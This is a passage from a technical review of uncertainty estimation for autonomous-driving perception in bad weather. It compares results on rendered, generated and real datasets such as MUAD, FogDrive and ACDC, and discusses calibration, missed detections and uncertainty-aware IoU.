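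The other three datasets show indoor scenes, aerial views and household objects. Indoors, the variance output flagged 83 to 91% of the inaccurate pixels, depending on network size, while learned confidence flagged only 27 to 37%. For the household objects, Landgraf and colleagues trained on almost 50,000 rendered images and tested on 457 photographs. The variance output was still the best method overall, but it flagged only 58 to 62% of the inaccurate pixels. The change from rendered to real images may partly explain this drop, though the scenes differ too.

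Landgraf and colleagues recommend the variance output but did not test it in bad weather. In MUAD, its ranking fell more than any other method's between clear and severe weather. The two studies use different networks, so DepthAnythingV2 may not have the same problem, but the MUAD result is a good reason to test for it.

### Detectors in MUAD's bad weather

Franchi and colleagues trained two kinds of object detector on MUAD's clear images. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them. They tested it with encoders of 101 and 50 layers, and compared it with Gaussian YOLOv3, which adds a variance to each box coordinate. All figures are percentages, for images without unknown objects:

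| Detector | mAP, clear | mAP, moderate | mAP, severe | PDQ, clear | PDQ, moderate | PDQ, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, 101 layers | 39.9 | 25.0 | 14.0 | 16.9 | 8.6 | 4.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, 50 layers | 38.4 | 25.2 | 13.3 | 15.0 | 8.2 | 3.9 |
| Gaussian YOLOv3 | 20.8 | 8.8 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The PDQ values without unknown objects, 4.1 and 3.9, are corrections. The preprint gives them as 0.041 and 0.0389%, and Franchi and colleagues repeat both figures in the conference version. These are almost certainly fractions instead of percentages. Read as percentages, they would make PDQ about a hundred times lower without unknown objects than with them, where it is 3.86% and 3.64%.

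With that correction, PDQ for the larger Faster R-CNN falls by 76% between clear and severe weather, and its mean average precision (mAP) falls by 65%. The difference is not necessarily due to worse uncertainty estimates, because PDQ also falls when a detector misses objects or outputs false boxes, and the published totals don't separate these causes.

Gaussian YOLOv3 has the lowest PDQ in every condition, even though PDQ rewards realistic box variances. Its mAP in clear weather is only about half that of Faster R-CNN, so it probably finds too few objects for its variances to help.

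We can learn little from the same experiment about whether detectors notice unknown objects. MUAD has boxes only for pedestrians, cars, vans, traffic lights and traffic signs, so a detector gets no penalty for ignoring a moose but gets a false detection if it labels the moose a car. The larger Faster R-CNN's mAP falls from 39.9% to 35.9% in clear scenes with unknown objects, which could be due to such false detections, to objects that hide others, or to different streets.

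Ordinary training also makes a detector less likely to report unknown objects, because the detector learns to treat every part of an image without a labelled object as background, including any unlabelled animals.

### FogDrive and the choice between defogging and retraining

Panwar and colleagues built FogDrive to compare ways of coping with fog. It contains 666 scenes of 20 seconds from the CARLA simulator, half by day and half at night. Each scene has a clear version and three foggy ones, with visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m, and the same vehicles are in the same places in every version. The simulated car has four cameras, a lidar and a forward radar. The experiments measure accuracy, not uncertainty, but they show what kind of error an uncertainty estimate would have to detect.

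In one of them, a YOLOv8 detector processes camera images with or without a program that removes the fog. These are the mAP scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, where the same detector reached 0.692 on clear images:

| Detector and input | 165 m | 100 m | 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear images, given foggy ones | 0.561 | 0.459 | 0.272 |
| The same, after defogging with dark channel prior | 0.627 | 0.557 | 0.438 |
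| The same, after defogging with DehazeFormer-S | 0.585 | 0.501 | 0.327 |
| Trained on foggy images | 0.693 | 0.716 | 0.647 |

Defogging recovers at most half of the loss, far less than training on fog does. Panwar and colleagues trained DehazeFormer-S, a neural network from 2023, further on FogDrive, but it only matched dark channel prior, a 2009 method that needs no training.

The further training did make DehazeFormer-S much better at restoring the clear image. At 165 m visibility, its peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of how closely two images match pixel by pixel, was 26.4 decibels, compared with 13.0 for dark channel prior. Dark channel prior exaggerates contrast, which looks unnatural but seems to help the detector. Panwar and colleagues conclude that engineers should choose a defogging method by how well the detector works afterwards.

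Defogging could also make an uncertainty estimate too low, though FogDrive doesn't test this. A defogged image looks clear but still lacks the light from distant vehicles. An estimate that responds to the washed-out look of fog might therefore fall after defogging without a matching improvement in detection.

Panwar and colleagues tested how the choice of training fog affects detectors that locate vehicles in three dimensions. They trained one lidar detector and one detector that combines lidar with cameras on light fog only, dense fog only, or a mixture. A mixture gave the best mAP in five of six comparisons. The exception was the combined detector in dense fog, which scored 0.776 after training on dense fog alone and 0.750 after training on the better mixture.

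Many of these differences are small, and the scores are biased upward because Panwar and colleagues report, for each test set, the stage of training that did best on that same set. Engineers couldn't know in advance which stage that would be. The smaller mixture also used slightly more scenes than the single-density sets (24% of those available, compared with 20%).

Adding radar to cameras and lidar raised mAP from 0.768 to 0.778 in light fog, from 0.761 to 0.773 in moderate fog, and from 0.655 to 0.663 in dense fog. The gain was smallest in dense fog, where one would expect radar to help most because cameras and lidar are weakest. Panwar and colleagues point out that their radar covers only 43% of the vehicles within range and lacks echo strength, which real systems use. By their description, the version with radar also received further training after the version without it had finished,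 so longer training may account for some of the gain.

FogDrive would suit a direct test of uncertainty, because only the fog changes between versions of a scene. Researchers could check whether a detector's confidence falls at the same rate as its accuracy, or whether its box variances grow, as visibility drops from 165 to 50 m.

### Calibration of detectors in fog and at night

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, measured detector calibration on photographs. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC's images of fog, rain, snow and night. The detectors were three versions of YOLO, a Faster R-CNN and DETR, which uses a transformer.

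Night was again the hardest condition, with mAP up to 63% lower than on clear images. Averaged over the four conditions, DETR kept 69% of its clear-weather score, the lowest share of the five detectors. The YOLO detectors had the lowest ECE, so their confidence best matched how often their boxes were correct.

Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses solely to the environment, but the training images come from the United States and the test images from Switzerland, with different cameras. A test on ACDC's clear photographs could have separated the effect of the environment from that of the change in country and camera. Some results by class also rest on very few objects, since the fog images contain 23 buses and the night images 22 trucks.

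A detector's ECE depends on which boxes researchers include. A detector produces many candidate boxes with low scores, and a car would discard those below a threshold. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) reports that Kuzucu and colleagues (2024) showed that common test procedures measure calibration and accuracy on different sets of boxes. They proposed measuring both on the boxes that a car would use.

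Kuzucu and colleagues also corrected detector confidences with isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy measured at that level on labelled images and keeps the boxes in the same order of confidence. On Cityscapes photographs with added fog, this lowered the calibration error from 18.5 to 10.0, on a measure that also accounts for how well the boxes fit. The boxes still fitted less well in fog, because recalibration changes only the scores.

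A detector can have a perfect ECE and still be dangerous. Suppose a set of foggy images contains 100 pedestrians, and a detector outputs 20 boxes, each with a confidence of 0.9, of which 18 are correct. Its confidence equals its accuracy, so its ECE is zero, but it has missed 82 pedestrians.

### Objects without a box

In FogDrive's dense fog, detectors fail mainly by missing objects. For the detector trained on clear images, the share of vehicles found fell from 62% to 25%, while the share of its boxes that were right fell only from 81% to 69%. Taylor and colleagues describe a similar imbalance in a 2023 study by Oksuz and colleagues, who applied a Faster R-CNN trained on one collection of driving photographs to another. It missed 58% of the objects, but only 13% of its boxes were wrong.

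Missed objects are the hardest errors for an uncertainty estimate because every method for estimating box uncertainty needs a detected box. Without one, a variance output has no coordinates to apply to, and an ensemble can't disagree about an object that none of its members detects. The guarantee of conformal intervals around boxes also covers only objects that the detector has found.

Some missed objects do leave a trace inside the detector, in the form of a candidate box whose score was too low. Lowering the threshold recovers these objects, at the price of more false alarms. Taylor and colleagues measured that price for YOLOv8x, a large version of YOLO that they left unchanged. They used conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from intervals to other kinds of error. For *n* labelled images from one kind of weather, they chose the highest threshold that satisfies

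(*n* · *R* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

where *R* is the average share of objects missed per image and *α* is the largest share they would accept. With 100 images and *α* = 0.2, *R* can be at most 19.2%. On new images from the same conditions, the expected share of missed objects is then no more than 20%.

The first test used DAWN, a set of about 1,000 traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms. With a separate threshold for each kind of weather, the detector missed about 19% of objects in each condition and produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. With a single threshold for all of DAWN, it missed 25% of objects in fog.

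Limiting missed objects led to many more false alarms at night. On BDD100K, a threshold set on clear days left 28 to 36% of objects undetected at night. Thresholds set on night images reduced this to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. At ten images per second, that is at least 430 false boxes every second. A car can ignore boxes that vanish in the next image, but far too many would remain for it to brake for each one.

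The method also requires information about the current weather. Taylor and colleagues tried to get this from the camera image, but they report that their estimators did not isolate fog.

They therefore propose that engineers choose the number *λ* of false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed object. A second model estimates the probability *p* that each candidate box is real, and the detector keeps the box if

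*p* ≥ 1 / (1 + *λ*)

The rule compares expected losses. Discarding the box incurs a loss of *λ* if it is real, so *λp* on average, while keeping it incurs a loss of 1 if it is false, so 1 − *p* on average. With *λ* = 9, the detector keeps every box with at least a 10% chance of being real. This works only if *p* is calibrated in the current weather. If fog makes the model assign a *p* of 0.05 to boxes when half of them contain real pedestrians, the rule discards them all.

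No threshold helps if the detector produces no candidate box for an object. Taylor and colleagues note that some limits on missed objects are then impossible to guarantee. A planner would need another source of information, such as radar or a network that gives an output for every pixel. A depth map, for example, can show something in the lane even if the detector has not drawn a box around it. But if both networks use the same camera, fog degrades the images they both rely on, and they may miss the same pedestrian.

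## Whether results on synthetic images predict results on real ones

Most of the results so far on fog and unknown objects come from rendered scenes. They could support three claims about real roads. The weakest is that networks rank in the same order on synthetic and real images. A stronger claim is that a network gets the same score on both. The strongest is that it makes the same mistakes on both, such as missing pedestrians beyond a certain distance.

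Results on synthetic images can rank networks correctly without predicting their scores on real images, and they can predict a score without predicting the errors behind it. Suppose three networks have an mIoU of 70%, 60% and 50% in synthetic fog and 50%, 40% and 30% in real fog. The order is the same, but every synthetic score is 20 points too high. Another network might score 50% on both but make different errors, missing distant pedestrians in real fog and confusing road with pavement in synthetic fog. A correct ranking is enough for a car maker that only wants to choose a network, but not for one that wants to know whether the network is safe in fog.

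### Ranking networks on generated images

Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, tested the first claim on 40 segmentation networks trained only on Cityscapes' clear daytime photographs. They made the test images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image diffusion model. They added ControlNet, a network that makes the generated image follow a label map, and trained it only on Cityscapes.

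They then gave the generator label maps from the Cityscapes validation set, with captions ending in phrases such as "in fog". It produced a new picture of each street with the same layout, so the existing labels still applied. The team used no bad-weather photographs of its own, although Stable Diffusion had presumably learned what fog looks like from its original training images.

Each network received an mIoU on the generated images and another on real ACDC photographs of the same weather. Across the 40 networks, these scores had the following Pearson correlations, where 1 means that they lie exactly on a rising straight line:

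| Source of test images | Night | Rain | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| SDXL, a larger version | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| TSIT, an older generator trained on real bad weather | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 | – |
| Fog computed from a physical formula | – | – | – | 0.82 |

If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, two randomly chosen networks have the same order in both tests with probability ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π. This is 82% for a correlation of 0.85 and 78% for 0.77. The order is less likely to match when the two networks are of similar quality, and developers often have to choose between such networks.

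The results were weakest for fog. The networks' scores on ordinary clear Cityscapes photographs had a correlation of 0.78 with their scores in real fog, so the default generator's foggy images were no better for ranking the networks than the clear photographs. SDXL did better, but Loiseau and colleagues had tuned its settings to get better images, which may explain part of the gain. The generated images were much more useful for night, where their correlation was more than twice that of the clear photographs.

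These correlations are also imprecise. If the 40 networks were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 0.77 would run from about 0.60 to 0.87. But eight of them are versions of SegFormer, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Loiseau and colleagues found that about 500 generated images were enough for a stable correlation. At four seconds per image, one graphics card can produce them in just over half an hour, whereas labelling 500 bad-weather photographs at ACDC's rate would take about 1,650 hours. But the Cityscapes validation set has only 500 label maps, so any further images must reuse the same streets. About 500 images were therefore enough to rank these networks on those streets, but they may not be varied enough to reveal rare failures.

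### The objection of Taori and colleagues

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions and found little or no transfer of robustness from synthetic changes to natural ones.

Their main concern was that good networks tend to do well on every test. Scores on altered images and on new photographs can therefore correlate even if the alteration has nothing to do with what changed in the photographs. To remove this effect, they defined effective robustness:

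*ρ* = acc₂ − *β*(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is a network's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy under the shift, and *β*(acc₁) is the accuracy under the shift of ordinary networks with the same standard accuracy. Suppose ordinary networks with 80% standard accuracy fall to 70% under the shift, and those with 90% fall to 80%. If network A falls from 80% to 75% and network B from 90% to 76%, A has an effective robustness of +5 points and B of −4, although B is still one point more accurate under the shift.

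Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between effective robustness on artificially corrupted images and effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of photographs meant to reproduce the original ImageNet test set. For adversarial attacks, which change pixels to cause errors, the correlation was −0.05.

Loiseau and colleagues agree that test images must be realistic, but argue that generators can now produce them. As evidence, they compare SDXL with an older, simple fog effect of the kind Taori and colleagues used. Results on images with the simple effect had a correlation of 0.70 with results on real fog, lower than the 0.78 for clear photographs. For images made with SDXL, the correlation was 0.89.

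This answers the complaint about realism but only partly the one about accuracy, because the correlations use raw mIoU. The published figures do allow a further check. Let *r* be the correlation between synthetic and real scores, and *c* the correlation between clear and real scores. If *r* is larger than *c*, the correlation that remains between synthetic and real scores after a linear adjustment for clear scores is at least

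√((*r*² − *c*²) / (1 − *c*²))

Whatever the correlation between synthetic and clear scores, the remaining correlation is at least 0.68 for SDXL's fog and at least 0.81 for the default generator at night, where *c* is less than half of 0.85. For the default generator's fog, *r* is below *c*, so the remaining correlation could be zero. Generated night images and SDXL's fog therefore seem to measure something that clear photographs don't, though estimates from 40 related networks could be quite inaccurate.

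The two studies also compared different things. Taori and colleagues compared results averaged over many synthetic corruptions to results on new photographs that involved no particular change of weather, whereas Loiseau and colleagues compared generated night images to real ones. Taori and colleagues say their averages don't rule out a specific synthetic change predicting a specific natural one.

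*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion from simple corruptions. It reports a very strong correlation between Cityscapes-trained networks' average score over 15 corruptions and their score on ACDC, and concludes that researchers need not photograph such conditions. But the 15 include noise, blur and JPEG compression, and the correlation for the fog corruption alone was weak, though the one for snow was strong. One would expect these results if the average mostly measured general quality, and the analysis doesn't adjust for clear-weather accuracy.

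### Scores and individual mistakes

A correlation stays the same if every synthetic score rises by 20 points or falls by half, so a car maker can't use the correlations to predict what mIoU to expect in real fog. To convert synthetic scores into real ones, engineers would have to test at least some networks on real photographs.

The scores are likely to differ. The phrase "in fog" doesn't specify a visibility, so the generated fog may be thinner or thicker than ACDC's. The layouts come from fair-weather streets, so they have as many pedestrians and cyclists as on a dry day, in the same places. The default generator works at 512 × 512 pixels, half the height of a Cityscapes photograph. A pedestrian 100 m away who is 34 pixels tall in the photograph would be 17 pixels tall in the generated image, so the test is least informative about distant pedestrians, whom fog hides first.

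Correlations for individual classes are a step towards comparing mistakes, and most are lower than the overall figures. These are some of Loiseau and colleagues' results:

| Class | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Person | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Rider | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Bicycle | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Wall | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
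| Sky | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

By the same formula as before, a correlation of 0.27 means that synthetic and real images rank two networks in the same order 59% of the time, little better than chance. A developer could hardly use generated fog to choose the network that best recognises riders. The correlation may be low partly because the real images contain few riders, which makes the scores noisy. Even a perfect correlation for a class would not show whether a network misses the same riders in both kinds of image.

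The labels can be wrong too. If the generator leaves out a distant pedestrian who is in the label map, a network that correctly detects no pedestrian there is penalised. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, reduce this problem for edited everyday photographs by discarding poor images and using another segmentation network to exclude regions that the editing seems to have damaged. In fog, such a filter could remove the wrong regions, because the filtering network may confuse a pedestrian whom fog has made hard to recognise with one whom the generator has drawn badly.

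A realistic appearance does not guarantee a useful test either. Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images by their feature vectors, and lower values mean greater similarity. The FID to ACDC's real fog was 163 for Stable Diffusion's fog, 183 for fog computed from the physical formula and 185 for clear photographs. Yet testing on the computed fog ranked the networks at least as well as testing on Stable Diffusion's fog.

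In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), a jury of vision-language models, which answer questions about images, accepted 92.5% of the snow scenes from each of two generators and 91.7% of the real snow scenes from ACDC. The test included only 40 real images per condition, so the difference is negligible. Because the acceptance rates are so close, such a jury can't be used to select images that are as hard for a perception network as real snow.

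*Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) evaluates generators more directly, by training detectors on their images and testing the detectors on real ACDC photographs. This measures how useful the images are for training rather than for testing. It also requires labelled bad-weather photographs, which the generated images are meant to replace.

### Correcting confidence with generated images

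The weather correlations are for accuracy, and the most accurate models aren't necessarily the best calibrated. Loiseau and colleagues cite a 2023 study by de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, which found that recent segmentation networks are much more robust on real photographs from new conditions but not significantly better calibrated.

They therefore tested whether generated images can correct a network's confidence. They fitted temperature scaling on generated images of each condition and measured ECE on the real photographs. ECE fell for 92.5% of the 40 networks in fog, 100% in rain, 95% in snow and 90% at night. Fitting on real photographs of the same condition worked better, even though it used one temperature per network and fitting on generated images used one per class. With one temperature per network in both cases, fitting on generated images worked clearly better than fitting on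 Cityscapes photographs taken in clear weather.

These percentages include improvements of any size. A network whose ECE falls from 0.40 to 0.38 counts as a success, even though a planner still couldn't use its confidence as a probability.

Another experiment suggests that the weather in the generated images hardly matters. Loiseau and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a variety of cities and weather conditions and generated 64 images for each of its 28 answers, which included Cairo, spring and tornado. Temperatures fitted on these images lowered ECE for every network in fog, rain, snow and darkness. When they left out the rain images, ECE in real rain still fell for every network.

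This helps engineers, who don't have to foresee every condition. It also weakens the case that the generated rain resembles real rain. The networks were probably overconfident on all unfamiliar images, and almost any difficult images would have led to a higher temperature. The same temperature could make a network underconfident on clear days.

### Unknown objects added to photographs

Loiseau and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion to paint 42 kinds of object, from armchairs to zebras, into clear Cityscapes photographs. They chose a square at random in the lower three quarters of the photograph, generated the object inside it and then reworked the area to hide the seam. A separate segmentation program outlined the object. This produced 23,040 images, from which they selected 656 realistic ones by hand. (The BRAVO competition uses some of these images.)

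Across the 40 networks, average entropy on unknown objects had a correlation of 0.94 between the generated images and RoadAnomaly21, the set of 100 real photographs of unknown objects. For detection scores such as AUROC and FPR95, the correlation was around 0.8 with the selected generated images and somewhat lower with all of them.

The team painted in ordinary cars to check whether the networks were responding to traces of the editing. The networks responded to these cars much as they did to real ones, so editing traces alone can't explain the high uncertainty on unknown objects.

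The generated objects also worked as outlier exposure. Adding the selected images to the training of an RbA network reduced its FPR95 on the real photographs from 11.8% to 8.1%. Pasting in objects from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, reduced it to 8.5%. Using all 23,040 images worked as well as using the selected ones, so realism seems to matter more for testing than for training.

The test covers only large, near objects in clear weather. The squares are 256 to 512 pixels high, a quarter to half of the image height. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a person 1.7 m tall fills such a square at 7 to 13 m. The list of unknown objects also includes "baby", which a network could reasonably label as a person.

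*ClimaOoD* (2025) adds the missing weather by generating whole scenes with unknown objects in several conditions. All four detection methods it tests do slightly worse in bad weather. For RPL, a method designed to find unknown objects, AUROC on city streets fell from 98.1% to 97.8%. The largest losses, in tunnels and at night, were 3 to 5 points of average precision.

In MUAD's rendered scenes, by contrast, moderate weather lowered DeepLabV3+'s AUROC by 23 points. Both results could be correct, since RPL is a specialised method and the weather in *ClimaOoD* may be milder. But they lead to opposite conclusions about whether weather is a serious problem for detecting unknown objects, and there are too few real photographs of unknown objects in fog to show which result is more typical.

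### Training on rendered scenes and testing on real ones

Franchi and colleagues measured the difference between rendered and real images by training on one and testing on the other. These are the results for DeepLabV3+ on real Cityscapes photographs:

| Training images | mIoU on Cityscapes |
|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 76.8% |
| MUAD | 16.7% |
| MUAD, colours matched to Cityscapes | 32.1% |
| GTA, from a video game | 32.9% |
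| SYNTHIA, an older rendered dataset | 29.5% |

Colour matching adjusts the brightness distribution of each colour channel in the rendered images to match that of the photographs. It almost doubled the score without changing any shapes or textures, so much of the original failure was due to superficial differences. Even after the correction, the network scored less than half as well as one trained on real photographs.

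Depth estimation transferred better to real images. On KITTI photographs, NeWCRFs had an RMSE of 4.75 m after training on MUAD, compared with 2.07 m after training on KITTI. Training on Virtual KITTI 2, a rendered dataset modelled on KITTI's streets, gave an RMSE of 4.04 m, so MUAD's different scenes probably explain some of its disadvantage.

A dataset that is poor for training can still be good for testing. Rendered images used to train a network for real streets must show everything it needs to recognise there, including the texture of real asphalt and the many ways real people look. A test meant to rank networks or uncertainty methods only requires that those that fail more often on real images also fail more often on rendered ones. If every network lost 30 points of mIoU because rendered asphalt looks odd, their order wouldn't change.

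But the transfer figures don't show that MUAD is a good test either. Showing that would require a comparison like the one Loiseau and colleagues made, but of uncertainty methods instead of networks. It would have to show, for example, that MC dropout finds unknown objects better than an ensemble in real bad weather, as it does on MUAD. Franchi and colleagues say that methods rank similarly on MUAD and on real data, and call this encouraging. They cite two earlier studies for the real data but give no correlation. One of those studies introduced an early version of the StreetHazards benchmark, whose test images are also rendered.

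### Fog and rain added to photographs

Altered photographs avoid some of these problems because the streets, people and textures are real. Foggy Cityscapes uses Koschmieder's law to add fog to the Cityscapes photographs, usually at three densities, the thickest with a visibility of 150 m. Rainy Cityscapes adds rain streaks and haze. The original labels remain valid, and every altered image has a clear version, so any difference between a network's outputs on the two comes from the alteration.

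In their study of semi-supervised segmentation, Landgraf and colleagues used both datasets to test uncertainty as well as accuracy. Neither the supervised network nor UniMatchV2 had trained on altered images. These are the results for the larger networks with an eighth of the Cityscapes labels, in the strongest fog and rain tested. The last column gives the share of wrong pixels whose uncertainty was above the median for the image:

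| Network and weather | mIoU | ECE | Wrong pixels with high uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, clear | 82.9% | 1.8% | 83.5% |
| Supervised, fog | 71.0% | 5.3% | 83.4% |
| Supervised, rain | 65.1% | 2.8% | 86.7% |
| UniMatchV2, clear | 84.0% | 2.2% | 58.6% |
| UniMatchV2, fog | 76.0% | 3.6% | 59.6% |
| UniMatchV2, rain | 70.1% | 2.4% | 63.1% |

UniMatchV2 segments better and is better calibrated in fog and rain, but as in clear weather, it is much more often certain where it is wrong. With half of the labels, this disadvantage shrinks to 5 points in rain, so it depends on the amount of labelled data.

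The last column uses each image's own median as the threshold, so an uncertainty estimate could get the same score in fog without rising at all. The nearly constant scores in that column therefore don't show that the estimates respond properly to fog.

The ECE of Landgraf and colleagues' supervised network rose from 1.8% to 5.3%, far less than the rise from 3.3% to 48.8% for ordinary softmax confidence in SHIFT's rendered fog. Their networks use the pretrained DINOv2 encoder, which may explain much of the difference. Fog with a visibility of 150 m is also fairly light for city streets, where most objects are much nearer. The study includes no real bad weather, so it can't show which increase is closer to what happens on a road.

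Computed fog also has less sensor noise than real fog. The formula multiplies the clear photograph, including its noise, by the transmission *t*. Where *t* is 5%, the noise and the contrast between a pedestrian and the background both fall to a twentieth, so the pedestrian's outline is as distinct from the noise as on a clear day, until rounding the pixel values removes it. In real fog, the camera still receives plenty of light, mostly from the fog itself, and the random arrival of that light produces about as much noise as on a clear day. Networks may therefore find faint objects more easily in computed fog, and their aleatoric uncertainty there may be too low for real fog.

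Hahner and colleagues point out that Cityscapes' depth measurements are incomplete and inexact, which leaves visible flaws in fog added to its images. They avoided this by adding fog to Synscapes, a rendered dataset with exact depth, but the software sometimes took the fog's brightness from a patch of blue sky and produced bluish fog.

They then trained two segmentation networks further on each kind of fog and tested them on real foggy photographs. For both networks, rendered scenes with exact fog worked better than real scenes with flawed fog, even with only 498 images of each. A mixture of the two generally worked even better.

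Training on light synthetic fog, with a visibility of 300 to 600 m, gave the best results. Training on fog with a visibility of 50 or 100 m sometimes made the networks worse in real fog than training on clear images alone. Perhaps the real photographs showed mostly light fog, or perhaps the formula produces less realistic fog as visibility falls. If the fog does become less realistic, tests in dense synthetic fog would be the least reliable.

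### Generated video

Testing whether uncertainty falls as a car approaches an object in fog, or stays high behind a drop on the lens, requires video rather than single images. Driving world models could provide this video. They are generative models trained on driving video to predict how a scene continues, and some can now change the weather in an existing recording.

*RealWeather* (2026) adapts a world model to add bad weather to clear driving videos. No recordings exist of the same drive, with the same traffic, in both clear and bad weather, so the method creates training pairs by removing the weather from real bad-weather videos. The paper reports more realistic weather and fewer changes to the scene than with simulation or general video editing.

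As with single images, a perception network may not be equally uncertain on generated and real video, even if the generated video looks realistic. If the video generator slightly brightens a pedestrian's outline so that the scene stays recognisable, the network will be too confident. The fog must also thin correctly as the car approaches an object, but a model trained to produce plausible video isn't directly trained to follow Koschmieder's law.

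A test that uses generated video to estimate how often a system fails would also need events to occur at realistic rates. If one car in ten brakes sharply in a certain situation, about a tenth of the generated continuations should show this. *DriveOddsBench* (2026) examines whether driving world models are calibrated to real-world odds in this way. But even a well-calibrated generator could produce fog that is too easy to see through.

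*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) comes closer to a direct check of uncertainty, though it uses a simulator instead of a world model. It measures disagreement among several perception networks in simulated and real adverse conditions. Poor light, such as from fog or a low sun, affected perception most, and performance fell with distance. A planner would need the amount of disagreement at a given distance, which is harder to reproduce in simulation than broad trends like these.

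It is unclear whether anyone has compared uncertainty estimates on generated bad-weather video with estimates on real recordings. Researchers could do a simple version with single images, using ACDC's matching clear photographs. They could have a world model add fog to a clear photograph, run the same network on the generated image and the matching real foggy one, and compare ECE and average uncertainty at each distance. The traffic would differ between the two images, so the comparison would work best for roads, buildings and signs. Researchers would also need to estimate the visibility in the real photograph, because a difference in uncertainty might otherwise only reflect thicker fog in one image.

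## Measurements on real photographs of bad weather and unknown objects

Real photographs of fog and darkness avoid the doubts about synthetic images, but people often can't make out what is in them. An annotator working only from a night photograph must guess what the dark parts show or leave them blank, and tests usually ignore blank pixels. ACDC and MUSES, two datasets of Swiss roads, reduce this problem by giving annotators a second view of the same place.

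### How ACDC marks unclear pixels

For ACDC, Sakaridis and colleagues drove each route once in fog, darkness, rain or snow and again on a clear day. They recorded one adverse condition at a time, so the fog images, for instance, are daytime images without rain or snow. They matched the GPS tracks of the two drives to pair each of the 4,006 adverse-condition images with a clear-day image taken from roughly the same position.

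The annotators labelled each image in two rounds. In the first, they saw only the bad-weather image and labelled only the pixels whose class was certain. In the second, they filled gaps and corrected mistakes using the clear photograph and the video from which the bad-weather image came. The clear photograph shows buildings, kerbs and signs, but not a pedestrian who crossed the road in the dark. To label such a pedestrian, the annotators had only the neighbouring frames of the night video, so the second round probably recovered fewer hidden people than hidden walls.

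A pixel is "invalid" if its label changed between the rounds and "valid" if it stayed the same. The class of an invalid pixel is known, but a person could not reliably identify it from the bad-weather image alone. Pixels that remained unclear in the second round have no label, and researchers leave them out of training and testing. Researchers can therefore use the dataset to test uncertainty about things that are hard to see, but not about things that nobody could identify even with help.

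### Uncertainty-aware IoU

The score that uses these marks comes from an earlier project on night photographs, which Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2019), in *Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation*, labelled in much the same way. The ordinary IoU of a class is

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the pixels of the class that the network labels correctly, FN those it labels as something else, and FP the pixels of other classes that it wrongly assigns to this one. Now let the network answer "invalid" wherever its confidence is below a threshold *θ*. On a pixel that the annotators also marked invalid, this answer is a true invalid (TI) and counts as a success. On a valid pixel it is a false invalid (FI) and counts as a failure. The uncertainty-aware IoU is then

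UIoU = (TP + TI) / (TP + TI + FP + FN + FI)

Suppose pedestrians cover 100 pixels of a night image, 60 of them under a street lamp (valid) and 40 in shadow (invalid). The network labels 55 of the lit pixels and 10 of the shaded ones correctly, and it also labels 10 background pixels as pedestrian. The score depends on where its confidence is low:

| | High confidence everywhere | Low on all 40 shaded and 5 correct lit pixels | Low on 45 correct lit pixels |
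|---|---|---|---|
| TP | 65 | 50 | 20 |
| TI | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| FP | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| FN | 35 | 5 | 35 |
| FI | 0 | 5 | 45 |
| UIoU | 59% | 82% | 18% |

UIoU equals ordinary IoU when the network's confidence is high everywhere. Sakaridis and colleagues prove that UIoU can exceed IoU at some threshold if the network makes at least one error on the invalid pixels and is less confident on every invalid pixel than on every valid one. A threshold between the two groups then turns every error on the invalid pixels into a success without changing the results on the valid ones.

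The score rewards a network for reporting low confidence where people are uncertain, whether or not the network's own label is wrong there. If a network mislabels a clearly visible pedestrian, low confidence barely improves the score, because a false invalid lowers the pedestrian class's score as much as a wrong label does, even though low confidence would be much more useful to a planner.

### Results on ACDC

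To avoid choosing a threshold, ACDC averages UIoU over many thresholds between 0 and 1. The table gives this average (AUIoU) for DeepLabv3+ networks trained on ACDC's own bad-weather images, with three sources of confidence:

| Confidence | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% everywhere | 68.7 | 59.2 | 73.5 | 70.5 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 66.4 | 59.1 | 70.6 | 67.9 |
| The annotators' own marks | 73.1 | 67.1 | 75.0 | 72.0 |

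Softmax confidence performs worse than a constant confidence value, which gives no estimate of uncertainty, and Sakaridis and colleagues conclude that softmax is a poor proxy for confidence. They also trained a network on the invalid marks, but its learned confidence also scored lower than the constant (52.0 compared with 53.0).

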